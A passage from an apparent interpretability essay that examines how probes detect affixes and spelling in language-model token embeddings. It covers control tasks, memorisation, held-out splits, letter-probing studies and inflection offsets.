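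The more features are active, the smaller the overlaps must be. Suppose each unwanted product is at most 0.01 in size and each feature has a strength of at most 1. Twenty other active features can then shift the reading by at most 0.2, which is tolerable for a yes-or-no feature, but two hundred could shift it by 2, twice the size of the signal. The embedding contains only what the token determines, while later layers add the topic, the language, the grammar and much else. A suffix that is easy to read from the embedding may therefore be hard to read five blocks later.

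## What can a dense probe prove about a feature fixed by the token?

The argument against affix neurons requires that a weighted sum of the embedding's entries can reveal the affix. A dense linear probe searches for such a sum, but when a feature depends only on the token, the probe can score well by memorising which tokens have the feature.

Probes for grammar run a similar risk. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to output "verb" whenever its input is the embedding of "walk". This shortcut fails in "a long walk", where "walk" is a noun, but it always works for a feature like "ends in 'ly'", because "quickly" ends in "ly" in every sentence.

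### Random labels as a yardstick

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They gave each word type a random label, the same for every occurrence of the word, and called predicting these labels a control task. Because the labels are random, a probe has to learn them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents this as the baseline for judging probes.

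Their main example was part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags. For the control task, they drew random tags in roughly the natural proportions. The probes read the first layer of ELMo, a language model that predates most transformers and whose vectors depend on context. The accuracies were, in per cent:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
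| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a large hidden layer to the probe raised its accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones. But even the linear probe got 71% of the random tags right, so restricting a probe to weighted sums doesn't stop it from memorising.

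Hewitt and Liang require a control task to have "structure", meaning that the word type alone determines the label, and "randomness", meaning that the labels follow no pattern across words. A token-determined feature has this structure by definition. It differs from a control task only in that its labels may follow a pattern. A probe can predict the labels without using that pattern if the test tokens were also in its training set.

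Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues point out in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that the best possible "probe" for a control task is a lookup table with no learned weights. It returns the stored label for a known word and the most common label for a new one. A similar table would give the correct "-ly" label for every token it had stored.

This makes selectivity nearly useless for affixes when the probe saw the test tokens in training. Suppose the embedding had an entry that was 1 for tokens ending in "ly" and 0 for others. A dense probe could score 100% on the real labels by using that entry and 100% on random labels by memorising them, for a selectivity of zero. So low selectivity wouldn't show that the feature was hard to read from the embedding.

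The cause of a high control score is also in some doubt. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a prompt-based probe reached 74.48% accuracy on random part-of-speech tags, and disputes the assumption that such accuracy comes from the probe alone. The objection is fair for embeddings, because a probe can memorise tokens only if their vectors differ, and some sets of vectors make this easier than others.

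### Three thousand tokens in 4,096 dimensions

Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe on the embeddings of 3,000 token types, each with 4,096 dimensions. The probe has 4,097 adjustable numbers, which are its 4,096 weights and a threshold. It fits the labels perfectly if the weighted sum minus the threshold equals 1 for every "yes" token and −1 for every "no" token. These conditions form 3,000 linear equations in 4,097 unknowns. If the embeddings are in general position, the equations have a solution for any set of labels, so every labelling is readable under Cover's formula. The probe could therefore reach 100% accuracy on its training tokens even if the researcher had labelled them at random.

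Perfect training accuracy is therefore uninformative here, and it doesn't even constrain the labels of new tokens. If we add another 1,097 token types in general position and label them in any way, some linear probe will still fit all 4,097 perfectly. If a probe trained on only the first 3,000 labels the new ones correctly, the arrangement of the embeddings must have helped.

Testing a probe on new text doesn't rule out memorisation, because a word such as "quickly" has the same embedding in every sentence. Using vectors from later layers, which vary with context, doesn't rule it out either, because Hewitt and Liang's probes memorised arbitrary word labels from ELMo's vectors, which also vary with context.

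Memorisation also complicates the comparison between dense and sparse probes. A probe on k neurons can fit arbitrary labels for k + 1 token types in general position, which is two types for one neuron and 1,025 types for 1,024 neurons. Gurnee and colleagues point out that sparse probes have too little capacity to memorise. But this difference in capacity means that a dense probe could do well and a sparse one badly on a feature that the model doesn't represent at all. They reported the same difference in performance for affixes. A few hundred common token types make up much of any text, so a probe can benefit from memorising only part of the vocabulary. Without the affix dataset, there is no way to tell how much memorisation helped the dense probe.

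A probe tested on token types held out of training can't succeed by memorising which tokens have the label. A score well above chance then shows that tokens with the label have something in common in the embedding space, though what they share may not be the affix.

To check the dataset, a researcher can replace each token's embedding with a random vector, which still identifies the token but has no relation to its spelling or use. A probe should then score at chance on held-out types, and a higher score means that the dataset leaks information about the answers. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters and how do they know it?*, used this control when they probed embeddings for individual letters, and the probe's F1 on random embeddings stayed between 47 and 54 for the English models. They also tested whether a probe could tell if one token was a substring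 of another, as "ome" is of "some", and here random embeddings reached an F1 of 70. Only the longer token was kept from appearing in both the training and test sets, so the probe could learn that short strings such as "en" are often substrings and strings such as "emies" rarely are.

A similar control keeps the real embeddings but shuffles the yes and no labels among the token types. A probe retrained on the shuffled labels should again score at chance on held-out types, so selectivity on those types is the original probe's accuracy minus chance.

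Description length can also distinguish labels that follow a pattern in the embeddings from an arbitrary list, and *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) applies it to Hewitt and Liang's setting. It is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the embeddings. Labels from 3,000 fair coin tosses take 3,000 bits on average, however good the embeddings are. Labels for a feature that is easy to read from the embeddings take far fewer, because a probe trained on the first few hundred can predict most of the rest.

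### Building a fair test for an affix

A probe can pass on held-out tokens and still have learned the wrong thing. Suppose the positive examples are words like "quickly" and the negative examples are random tokens like "table". The probe could succeed by detecting the spelling, the suffix or the part of speech. To tell these apart, the dataset needs words on which they disagree:

| Token | Ends in "ly" | Has the suffix "-ly" | Is an adverb |
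|---|---|---|---|
| quickly | yes | yes | yes |
| friendly | yes | yes | no |
| family | yes | no | no |
| often | no | no | yes |
| table | no | no | no |

If the researcher is testing for the suffix "-ly", then "family", "July" and "reply" should be negative examples. Without these lookalikes, a probe that detects only the last two letters would pass as a suffix detector. For the prefix "re-", the negative examples would include "red" and "reach", and the positive examples would include "redo" and "rewrite". If the researcher is testing for the spelling, these lookalikes become positive examples, and a probe that gets them wrong has probably learned the affix or something correlated with it.

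Part of speech is the most obvious shortcut for an "-ly" probe. Kaushal and Mahowald note that about 12% of American English words contain a "y", compared with 85% of adverbs. A probe could therefore detect "-ly" well from an embedding that encodes how a word is used in sentences but not how it is spelled. This shortcut fails if the data include the adverbs "often" and "soon" as negatives and the adjectives "friendly" and "costly" as positives. Prefixes need similar controls. "Re-" attaches mainly to verbs, so its negative examples should include many verbs.

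Related words must stay on the same side of the train/test split. If "quickly" is in the training set and "Quickly" in the test set, the probe may only need to recognise a near-duplicate. Kaushal and Mahowald kept all tokens with the same lemma, or dictionary form, together. For affixes, grouping by root would be safer, so that "write", "rewrite" and "rewriting" stay together.

A probe for affixes can also rely on word length and frequency. Adding an affix makes a word longer and usually rarer than its root. If the negative examples are mostly short, common tokens and the embedding reflects these properties, a probe can beat chance by labeling anything long or rare as positive. Pairing each positive example with a negative one of similar length and frequency, such as "slowly" with "family", controls for this.

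Perfect matching may be impossible because English has a limited number of lookalikes. If the test set has 50 and the probe classifies 40 correctly, its accuracy is 80%, with a 95% margin of error of about ±11 points. A restricted shuffle can help when the matching is imperfect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles labels only among states at the same position in a chain of reasoning, because position revealed part of the answer. An affix study could shuffle labels among tokens of the same length, frequency band and part of speech. A probe retrained on the shuffled labels could still use those three properties but not the affix, so the original probe's extra accuracy would show how much the embedding adds beyond them.

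### Three places to put the probe

A good held-out score from a linear probe on token embeddings shows that later layers could read the feature without any neuron having computed it. Only a probe on the embeddings can show this. The probe should be linear because the question is how easily the model can get at the feature. Pimentel and colleagues favour the most accurate probe available, however complex, for measuring how much information a vector contains. That measurement is unnecessary here because the token determines the feature, so we already know that its embedding contains the information.

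A dense probe's good score on the residual stream shows that a layer reading the stream at that point could use the feature, but not where the feature came from. It may have persisted from the embedding, or earlier neurons may have computed it and added it to the stream. To investigate, one could apply the probe weights learned on the embeddings to a later layer, adjusting only the scale and threshold. If they still predict the feature well, the original direction has probably survived.

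Context also complicates the interpretation. After "She spoke very", an adverb is likely, and the stream may reflect this whatever token comes next. Comparing layers is also risky. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first (97.2%), but its selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4. They suggest that word identity is harder to recover from the second layer. An affix probe's accuracy could likewise drop between layers because memorising has become harder, even if the affix hasn't faded.

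A good dense-probe score on neurons shows that the layer's activations carry the feature, but the feature may have become readable only after the nonlinearity. Asking whether a few units are enough makes sense only at this site. The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so individual neurons are more likely to be meaningful than individual entries in the residual stream.

### What a sparse probe can miss

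A sparse probe uses the smallest set of neurons that predicts the feature well, so it tends to leave out duplicates. If two neurons fire on the same tokens, adding the second doesn't improve the score. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest removing the neurons found so far and searching again. Without that step, we can't tell whether a good neuron for "-ly" is the only one or one of several.

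Filtering the neurons beforehand can also remove useful ones. Suppose neuron A outputs 2 if a token has a leading space, plus 1 if it has the affix, while neuron B outputs 1 if the token has a leading space and 0 otherwise. Half of the tokens have the affix, half have the space, and the two properties are independent. A's output is 0 or 2 without the affix and 1 or 3 with it, so the best single threshold on A classifies 75% of tokens correctly. B's average is the same with and without the affix, so a filter based on mean differences would rank it last. Yet A − 2B is 1 for every token with the affix and 0 for all others. Gurnee and colleagues used a solver that can prove it has found the best set of k neurons, but they ran the filter first, so the proof covers only the neurons the filter kept.

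The method of ranking neurons is easy to confuse with the classifier that uses them. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) separated them by pairing each of two classifiers with seven rankings, including a random one and three that put the worst candidates first. They tested 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer in multilingual BERT, a Google model that predicts missing words. They used "neurons" to mean the 768 entries of the model's hidden vectors rather than MLP neurons, but the problem is the same for both.

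In about half of the combinations, one classifier did better with a random or reversed ranking than the other did with its own best ranking. One reason was memorisation. The classifier that modelled each entry as a bell curve was often more accurate than the linear one but less selective. A high score for k neurons can therefore reflect a capable classifier as much as a good choice of neurons. This problem affects the 2023 study less because Gurnee and colleagues retrained the same kind of classifier for every selection method and compared the results with random neurons.

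### A readable feature may go unused

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, the main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense didn't help with the task. A probe could still read tense with 82.2% accuracy from a network that added up word vectors, compared with 82.4% when the same network was trained on an equal amount of ordinary data. No target word appeared in both the probe's training and test data, so memorising words can't explain the probe's accuracy.

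Much of the information came from the word embeddings, which had been trained beforehand on a different task. The probe's accuracy on this kind of network was 83.7% with pretrained embeddings and 60.1% with randomly initialized ones, where chance was 50%. These networks were not transformers, but the result is a reason for particular caution about token-determined features, because the embedding passes them to the rest of the network whether or not anything there uses them.

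*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether BERT uses a property by removing it from the model's final vectors. They trained a linear classifier for the property, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no new classifier did better than always choosing the most common label. A probe could tell with 85.1% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, but removing that information barely changed BERT's word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. The starting accuracy was high because the word itself was in the input. Removing detailed part-of-speech information deleted 585 directions and cut accuracy to 12.3%. Deleting 585 random directions cut it only to 56.5%, so much of the damage came from losing the part of speech. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal, though six is too few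 to say much about the general relationship.

Antverg and Belinkov found that the way of intervening matters too. For Spanish gender in one early layer, zeroing 50 entries of the hidden vector caused errors in only 1% of the predictions, so by that test alone the entries would have seemed irrelevant. But when they shifted the same 50 entries towards the values typical of the other gender, 49% of the predictions were wrong, and 37% were the right word in the wrong gender.

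Elazar and colleagues' method removes only the information that a linear classifier can find. If it were used to remove an affix from the embedding, the remaining vector may still identify the token, and later neurons could work out the affix again. If the predictions didn't change, the model might be ignoring the affix or recomputing it.

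## Do token embeddings hold spelling and affixes in readable form?

The argument against affix neurons holds only if a linear probe can read an affix from the embeddings of token types left out of the probe's training data. Researchers have mostly run such tests on letters, often with nonlinear probes. For affixes, the closest equivalent is to add a fixed vector to the embedding of "walk" and check whether the model treats the result as "walked". The letter results seem to conflict. In one study, linear probes correctly predicted the first letter of 98.7% of a model's alphabetic tokens, but a later paper on other models has a section called "Embeddings do not Know Characters".

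### Can a probe spell a token it has never seen?

A language model never receives the letters of a token such as "quickly", only its number in the vocabulary. Any spelling information in the embedding must therefore come from the contexts in which the token appears. In *Models In a Spelling Bee*, Itzhak and Levy (2021) trained a small transformer to write out a token's letters one at a time from its embedding alone. They trained it on 32,000 token types, tested it on 1,000 others, and averaged the results over ten random splits. The transformer spelled 32.9% of the unseen tokens without a mistake from GPT-2 Medium's embeddings, and none from random vectors.

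About half of this success depended on related words, such as "dog" in the training set and "dogs" in the test set. When Itzhak and Levy removed each test token's 20 nearest neighbours from the training set, along with every token that shared its lemma, GPT-2 Medium's score fell to 16.5%. The score for RoBERTa-Large, a model that predicts missing words, fell from 31.8% to 17.7%.

An embedding can score low on this test and still contain the spelling. Itzhak and Levy also tested CharacterBERT, which computes each word's embedding from its letters. With related words removed, the probe spelled only 12.9% of whole words correctly from those embeddings, compared with 9.9% for RoBERTa-Base. But when they trained embeddings specifically for spelling, a new probe spelled 93.5% of unseen tokens correctly. The probe can evidently recover spelling when the embeddings encode the letters in a convenient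 form.

They then trained RoBERTa-Large starting from embeddings of this kind. After 1,000 steps, its validation loss stayed within 0.01 of the loss of a model that started from random embeddings. Better access to spelling didn't help it predict missing words, so ordinary training may put little pressure on embeddings to make every letter readable.

Kaushal and Mahowald tested an easier task, predicting whether a given letter occurs anywhere in a token. They trained a nonlinear probe for each letter on equal numbers of tokens with and without it. Averaged over the alphabet, the F1 was 93.7 for GPT-J, an open model from EleutherAI, 86.4 for RoBERTa, 84.3 for GPT-2 and 78.5 for the version of BERT that keeps capitals. GloVe, an older set of word vectors, reached 67.6. Letters deep inside a token were nearly as easy to detect as early ones. For GPT-J, the probes detected 95.2% of letters in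 the first position and 94.5% in the second, and still beat chance ten letters in.

Some of the spelling information in token embeddings comes from grammar. A probe given only syntactic features, such as part of speech, predicted letters much better than the random control, though not well enough to explain the full result. Kaushal and Mahowald suggest that inconsistent tokenization also contributes. If the tokenizer keeps a word whole in one place and splits it in another, the whole word and its pieces appear in similar contexts, so the model can connect them.

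### A linear probe for each letter

Unlike nonlinear probes, linear probes can show that a later neuron could read a letter in one step. In 2023, two researchers posting on the forum LessWrong as MW and JB trained 26 linear probes on GPT-J's embeddings, one to detect each letter. The F1 scores were close to those of Kaushal and Mahowald's nonlinear probes.

They also trained 26 linear probes, one for each possible first letter. To predict a token's first letter, they chose the probe whose weight vector was closest in direction to the token's embedding. This was correct for 98.7% of the 46,893 tokens that consist of letters with or without a leading space. GPT-J itself named the first letter correctly about 96.7% of the time when given two examples in the prompt.

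The 98.7% figure is probably too high, because MW and JB scored the probes on all the tokens, including those in the training data. A linear probe can't memorise an arbitrary half of so many tokens, but it could more easily memorise the much smaller set that contains a rare letter. The linear letter-presence probes beat the nonlinear ones on the four rarest letters, J, Q, X and Z, and MW and JB suspect overfitting was the reason.

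Their interventions are better evidence. If the probes had only memorised tokens, pushing an embedding along the "M" direction shouldn't make GPT-J say that the word starts with "M". In 300 trials, they pushed a token's embedding along the direction of a randomly chosen wrong letter, and GPT-J named that letter about 94% of the time. It often still defined the word correctly. After a push towards "M", for example, it said that " body" starts with "M" but defined it as the physical structure of a living organism. However, the push was large. Its length was about 0.6, while a typical embedding lies about 1.0 from the average one, and a push half as long almost never changed the answer.

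Removing a letter was harder than adding one. When MW and JB deleted an embedding's component along the correct letter's direction, GPT-J still named the right letter for 94.5% of about 1,000 tokens. One reason is that most embeddings point slightly away from the other 25 directions, so a component of zero can still be the highest. The correct direction was still the closest match for 74.4% of tokens after the deletion. Reversing the component made the closest match wrong for 97.5% of tokens, but GPT-J's answer was wrong for only 25.2%. GPT-J apparently uses these directions along with something else, possibly a nonlinear trace of the letter or the token's identity.

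### The fifth letter is harder than the first

Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, tested whether language models can identify the letter at a particular position in a token. They gave Llama-3-8B, Gemma-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Amber-6.7B tokens that begin a word and consist of at least five lowercase letters. With three examples in the prompt, Llama-3-8B spelled 94.4% of its tokens perfectly and Amber spelled 58.9%. All four models got the first letter right more than 94% of the time and each of the next four letters right more than 70% of the time.

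For each of the first five letter positions in a token, Hiraoka and Inui trained a three-layer nonlinear probe to predict which of the 26 letters appears there from the token's embedding alone. They used ten-fold cross-validation, so the probe was always tested on unseen tokens. For Llama, Gemma and Qwen, it predicted the first letter with more than 80% accuracy. Accuracy fell with each later position, and the gap between the probe's accuracy and that of the model's own spelling widened. For Amber, the probe did much worse even on the first letter. Hiraoka and Inui write in a footnote that they chose a nonlinear probe because a linear classifier "was incapable of extracting character-level information from embeddings", but they give no scores there.

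Some of the decline may come from how Hiraoka and Inui split the data. They assigned tokens to training and test sets at random, so "walks" could be in one and "walked" in the other. These words share their first four letters but not their fifth, so a probe that detected the relationship would do better on early positions. Hiraoka and Inui also used the training loss to decide when to stop training, which could have lowered all the scores, because training loss can keep falling while a probe memorises its examples and gets worse on new ones.

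Hiraoka and Inui next looked for the layer at which the spelling becomes available. To predict the third letter of "token", for example, they prompted the model with the word and its first two letters, then probed the hidden state at the second letter, "o". In most of the models, accuracy was moderate in early layers, dipped in the middle ones, and jumped at what they call a "breakthrough" layer. In Llama-3-8B, this layer was a little less than halfway through the network. Near the final layer, the probes were almost perfect at every position, except in Amber, where the rise was smaller.

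Hiraoka and Inui conclude that later layers reconstruct the spelling. The layer results alone can't establish this, because the hidden state at "o" is at a different position from the word "token", and attention has to move the spelling between them. In three of the four models, the breakthrough came at the layer where attention to the word was strongest. The spelling may therefore have been readable at the word's own position much earlier, with the breakthrough only marking the layer where attention copied it to "o".

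Hiraoka and Inui's ablation gives more direct support. For each letter position, they removed the 100 neurons that most influenced Llama-3-8B's answer. Accuracy dropped modestly for the first two letters and more sharply from the third onwards. We would expect this if the embedding supplies the early letters in readable form and neurons have to compute the later ones. The evidence would be stronger with a comparison against removing 100 random neurons, which they don't report.

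### Why the letter studies disagree

The four studies set different tasks and used different safeguards:

| Study | What the probe predicts | Probe | Tested on unseen tokens? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itzhak and Levy | All the letters in order | Small transformer | Yes, with related words removed | 16.5% of tokens spelled exactly (GPT-2 Medium) |
| Kaushal and Mahowald | Whether a letter occurs | Nonlinear | Yes, with words of the same lemma kept together | F1 of 93.7 (GPT-J) |
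| MW and JB | The first letter | Linear | No | 98.7% (GPT-J) |
| Hiraoka and Inui | The letter in each of the first five positions | Nonlinear | Yes, but related words could be on both sides | Over 80% for the first letter, then falling (three of four models) |

Most of the disagreement disappears once we separate a letter's presence from its position. "Listen" and "silent" contain the same letters, so a probe could detect every letter in both words without recovering their order. Kaushal and Mahowald's scores barely fall for letters late in a token, which suggests that the embedding carries information about those letters but that their positions are harder to recover.

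Small errors on single letters also add up. If a probe were right 94% of the time about whether each letter occurs, and its errors were independent, it would get all 26 letters right for only about 20% of tokens (0.94²⁶). It would still have to put the letters in order, so an F1 of 94 for letter presence is compatible with spelling one token in six.

Results also differ between models, so a claim about what one model's embeddings contain may be false for another. On Kaushal and Mahowald's test, GPT-J scored 15 points higher than BERT with the same kind of probe. In Hiraoka and Inui's study, the embeddings of Amber, the model with the smallest vocabulary, were by far the worst.

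MW and JB read first letters from GPT-J with linear probes, but Hiraoka and Inui say that linear probes failed on their models. The models may differ, or testing on unseen tokens may have exposed a weakness that did not show in MW and JB's scores. The token sets also differ, since GPT-J's included capitalised words and short fragments. The interventions make it hard to dismiss the linear result for GPT-J. Whether linear probes can read first letters from newer models is still open. Someone could settle this with little work by running the same first-letter probe on all five models, keeping related words on the same side of the train-test split.

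### Beginnings and endings

These results are more informative about prefixes than about suffixes. The prefixes "un-" and "re-" are always the first two letters of the token, so good first-letter scores are encouraging, but the second letter also matters and is harder to read. A probe for "starts with 're'" might do better than two separate letter probes, because it could use anything else that such tokens have in common. MW and JB mention that linear probes worked "with varying degrees of success" for the first two and the first three letters, but they don't give scores.

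A suffix has a fixed position only when we count from the end of the token. For example, "-ly" takes up the fifth and sixth letters of "slowly" but the eighth and ninth of "extremely". Hiraoka and Inui's probes stop at the fifth letter, so they cover the whole suffix only in five-letter tokens such as "early". The decline in their scores therefore isn't evidence that suffixes are hard to read. Words with the suffix "-ly" tend to play similar roles in sentences, unlike words that merely have "l" as their fifth letter, and this could lead training to move their embeddings in a common direction. MW and JB found hundreds or thousands of tokens ending in "ing" clustered around a probe direction, but again report no score.

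### Adding a vector to make a plural

Pairs of grammatically related words provide a better test of suffixes. Linguists distinguish inflection, which changes the form of a word ("walk" to "walked"), from derivation, which makes a new word ("walk" to "walker"). If embeddings represent an affix consistently, the difference between the embeddings of a word with and without that affix should be about the same for every such pair.

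Reif, Kaplan and Schwartz (2025), in *Vocab Diet*, calculated these differences for pairs in which both words are single tokens, and averaged them for each type of change. They then added the average offset to a base word's embedding, inserted the sum into a prompt that repeats the same item several times, and checked which word the model wrote. For English words in Llama-3-8B, the model wrote the intended word this often:

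| Change | Target word is a single token | Target word is not a single token |
|---|---|---|
| Plural noun | 92% of about 800 | 30% of about 3,400 |
| Past tense | 71% of about 600 | 9% of about 2,900 |
| "-ing" form of a verb | 83% of about 200 | 17% of about 3,200 |
| Capital letter | 80% of about 6,000 | 72% of about 8,400 |
| "-er", as in "walker" | 8% of 12 | 0% of about 2,600 |
| "un-" | 0% of 3 | 0% of about 3,300 |
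| "re-" | 67% of 3 | 0% of about 1,800 |
| All derivation | 31% of 51 | 0% of about 31,400 |

The first column is slightly circular, because the offsets come from the same words being tested. With 800 plurals, each word barely affects the average, so the 92% is reliable. The second column avoids this problem but sets a harder task, because the model must recognise a vector for a word that has never had one and then write that word in several tokens. Letting the first ten layers process the vector raised these scores to 56% for plurals and 29% for the past tense, but only 3% for derivation.

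These results leave little doubt that Llama-3-8B's embeddings represent common inflections and capitals in a regular way. The evidence for or against a similar regularity in derivation is much weaker. Reif and colleagues suggest either that the model learns less linear structure for rare relations, or that they had too few pairs to estimate the offsets. They had only three pairs for "un-", so the average offset could be mostly noise.

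A constant offset also isn't quite the same thing as linear readability. Write the embedding of "walked" as

e(walked) = e(walk) + o + r,

where o is the average past-tense offset and r is whatever is peculiar to this word. A neuron with input weights w receives

w · e(walk) + w · o + w · r.

The middle term is the same for every past-tense verb, but if it equals 1 while the first term ranges from 0 to 3 across verbs, no threshold on this sum will separate past-tense verbs from the others. The probe needs weights that make the middle term large compared with the variation in the first. With thousands of dimensions, such weights probably exist for plurals and past tenses, though Reif and colleagues didn't train a probe to find them. A feature could also be readable without a constant offset if each inflected word differed from its base in its own way, as long as all the differences had a similar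 component along w.

The pattern in the table does not fit the 2023 conjecture well. Capitals are far more regular in the embedding than derivational affixes, so they should need neurons less, but Gurnee and colleagues reported roughly the opposite. The comparison is loose, however, because the affixes they tried in Pythia may have been inflections such as "-ed" and "-s", in which case the table fits their argument much better.

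Vocabulary size makes these results harder to apply to other models. Reif and colleagues found that offsets work better in models with vocabularies of about 8,000 to 10,000 English words, such as Llama 2 and Mistral, than in models with about 40,000, such as Gemma 2 9B. They suggest that a large vocabulary leads a model to represent each word form separately. In Hiraoka and Inui's study, by contrast, the model with the smallest vocabulary had the least readable spelling. The two studies used different methods and mostly different models, but together they suggest that embeddings can encode grammar well but spelling poorly.

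The offsets also work on ordinary tasks. Reif and colleagues replaced the embeddings of about 10,000 inflected or capitalised tokens in Llama-3-8B with sums of a base word and one or more offsets, at both the input and the output. They fine-tuned only the offsets. The average score on nine benchmarks fell from 62.9 to 62.1, but accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell by 8.3 points. They had excluded derivation and words the model had failed to recognise in the earlier test. In the version published in 2026, they report freeing 10–40% of vocabulary slots across several models and five languages, this time by training small additional modules.

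An affix may be easier to read from a vector after a linear map. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) studied attention heads in Llama-2-7b that copy a token's literal form. When they transformed the model's hidden states with these heads' weights, they could do arithmetic such as "coding − code + dance = dancing". Earlier layers may have contributed, since they used hidden states rather than token embeddings. But the result shows that the model's existing attention weights can isolate word form with a linear map, before any further neuron acts.

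### Does inflection remain readable in later layers?

A clear signal in the embedding could weaken or be obscured by other signals before a later layer uses it. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, tested this on 25 models, including the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from the 2023 study. They took words from annotated sentences in six languages and probed the residual stream after each layer for each word's lemma and inflection, such as past tense or plural.

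Linear probes identified the lemma with 80–100% accuracy in the early layers, but accuracy fell in later layers. In DeBERTa-v3-Large, it dropped from about 90% to 30% by the final layer. For English inflection, linear probes were 90–100% accurate at every layer, and a nonlinear probe did no better. Comparative and superlative adjectives were the hardest forms to identify, and comparatives were also among the hardest inflections for Reif and colleagues' offsets.

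Li and Subramani split their data by example rather than by word, so the probe could have memorised which words are past tense. They ran control tasks to check for this. Their results across layers also suggest that the probe didn't rely on memorisation. A probe that recognised inflected words one by one should get worse as words become harder to identify, but inflection stayed readable in layers where the lemma no longer was as easy to read. The probes were probably using something that different words have in common.

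This removes one worry about the embedding argument, at least for inflection, because a later neuron could read tense or number directly from the residual stream. But some of that signal may come from earlier neurons or the rest of the sentence rather than the embedding. The study doesn't test derivational affixes or spelling.

### Single dimensions

The probes so far used weighted sums of a whole vector. *Bag of Dims* (Nalagatla, Amazon Web Services, 2026) argues that the signs of individual dimensions, positive or negative, are enough to indicate a token's category. It is a company preprint, so it should carry less weight than a peer-reviewed study until others reproduce it.

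Nalagatla ran every vocabulary token through four language models without context and recorded its hidden state at one layer. For each of 175 categories, including animals, professions, numbers and grammatical classes, he picked 50 example tokens and looked for dimensions whose sign separated them from the rest of the vocabulary. He measured the separation by AUC, the probability that a random member of the category scores higher than a random other token, with ties counted as half, so chance is 0.5. The best single dimension averaged 0.77 to 0.84, depending on the model. Counting sign agreements over all the dimensions that passed a threshold raised the AUC to 0.975 to 0.993. In a comparison where this counting method scored 0.981, a trained linear probe reached 0.9997.

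Searching thousands of dimensions will always turn up a few that separate any 50 tokens from the rest fairly well. Nalagatla checked for this by scoring random sets of tokens, whose 99th percentile was between 0.64 and 0.69, depending on the model. The weakest real categories scored between 0.70 and 0.76, so chance alone is unlikely to explain them.

But a single dimension with an AUC of 0.80 is much less selective than a dedicated detector. It might be positive for 80% of a category's tokens and 20% of all others. With 50 category tokens in a vocabulary of 248,000, that means 40 correct detections and nearly 50,000 false positives. Modest scores like this could also arise if the model stored each category along a direction spread over many dimensions, since each dimension would carry a small share of it.

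The preprint's main results also don't properly test the embedding argument, because they come from hidden states late in the models. Nalagatla read these states after layer 24 of 32 in two of the models, layer 48 of 64 in the third, and the final layer in the fourth. A token on its own has no context, so the states depend only on its identity, but dozens of MLP layers had already processed it. A category may therefore be readable there because of neurons in those layers.

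## How can many neurons share one feature?

Gurnee and colleagues could read affixes from many neurons together but not from a few, and they attributed this to the embedding. Memorisation may explain part of the difference. Even without memorisation, neurons could represent an affix in at least four ways that would produce the same result, and only one of them fits their explanation.

### Four accounts of the same scores

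The neurons may only be passing on a pattern from the embedding. If "-ly" tokens share a direction in the residual stream, almost every neuron's activation shifts a little when the token ends in "-ly". Suppose each of 1,000 neurons shifts by a tenth of its standard deviation, and their remaining variation is independent. If half the tokens end in "-ly", a threshold on one neuron would classify 52% of tokens correctly, while a threshold on a weighted sum of all 1,000 would classify 94% correctly. Real neurons share their inputs, so the gain would be smaller, but a dense probe could still do well in a layer where no neuron detects "-ly".

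The affix "-ly" could instead be represented in superposition. Several polysemantic neurons would fire on "-ly" tokens, and each would also fire on a different set of unrelated tokens.

Another possibility is that "-ly" is a union of finer features. One neuron might fire on adverbs such as "quickly", another on adjectives such as "friendly", and a third on names such as "Emily" and "Kelly". If a label covered several suffixes, each suffix might have its own group of neurons.

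Alternatively, a coarse feature may have split as models grew. A small model would have one "-ly" neuron, while a large model would have several narrower ones. Gurnee and colleagues suggest a similar split for text in all capitals.

| Account | Best single neurons | What happens on one "-ly" token | Further sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed on from the embedding | Barely better than chance | Nearly all neurons shift slightly | Random mixtures of neurons do as well as single neurons |
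| Superposition | High recall, low precision | Several neurons fire together | Each neuron also fires on unrelated tokens |
| Union of finer features | High precision, low recall | One neuron fires and the others stay silent | Smaller models have no coarse neuron either |
| Splitting with size | High precision, low recall | One neuron fires and the others stay silent | A smaller model has a coarse neuron |

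The random mixtures used as controls in the 2023 study distinguish the embedding account from the other three. If the embedding account is right and the neurons only pass on a pattern, a random mixture of the whole layer should predict the affix about as well as a single neuron does. Under the other accounts, the best single neurons should predict it better than the mixtures do.

A researcher can distinguish superposition from a union or a split by checking whether the neurons fire on the same tokens. Gurnee and colleagues describe this check for athletes, where only one sport's neuron fires for each person. A union and a split look identical inside one model, so distinguishing them requires comparison with a smaller model. The Pythia models suit this comparison well because they share their training data. Gurnee and colleagues suggest looking for a few fine-grained neurons whose summed activations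 predict the activation of a coarser one.

However, neurons that fire together aren't always in superposition. A model could identify living female soccer players with three neurons, one each for being alive, being female and playing soccer. Each neuron would have high recall but low precision for such players. Similarly, a neuron for adverbs and a neuron for tokens ending in "ly" could together pick out the adverbs in "-ly". Each of these neurons fires for a recognisable category, whereas a neuron in superposition fires for a mix of unrelated inputs.

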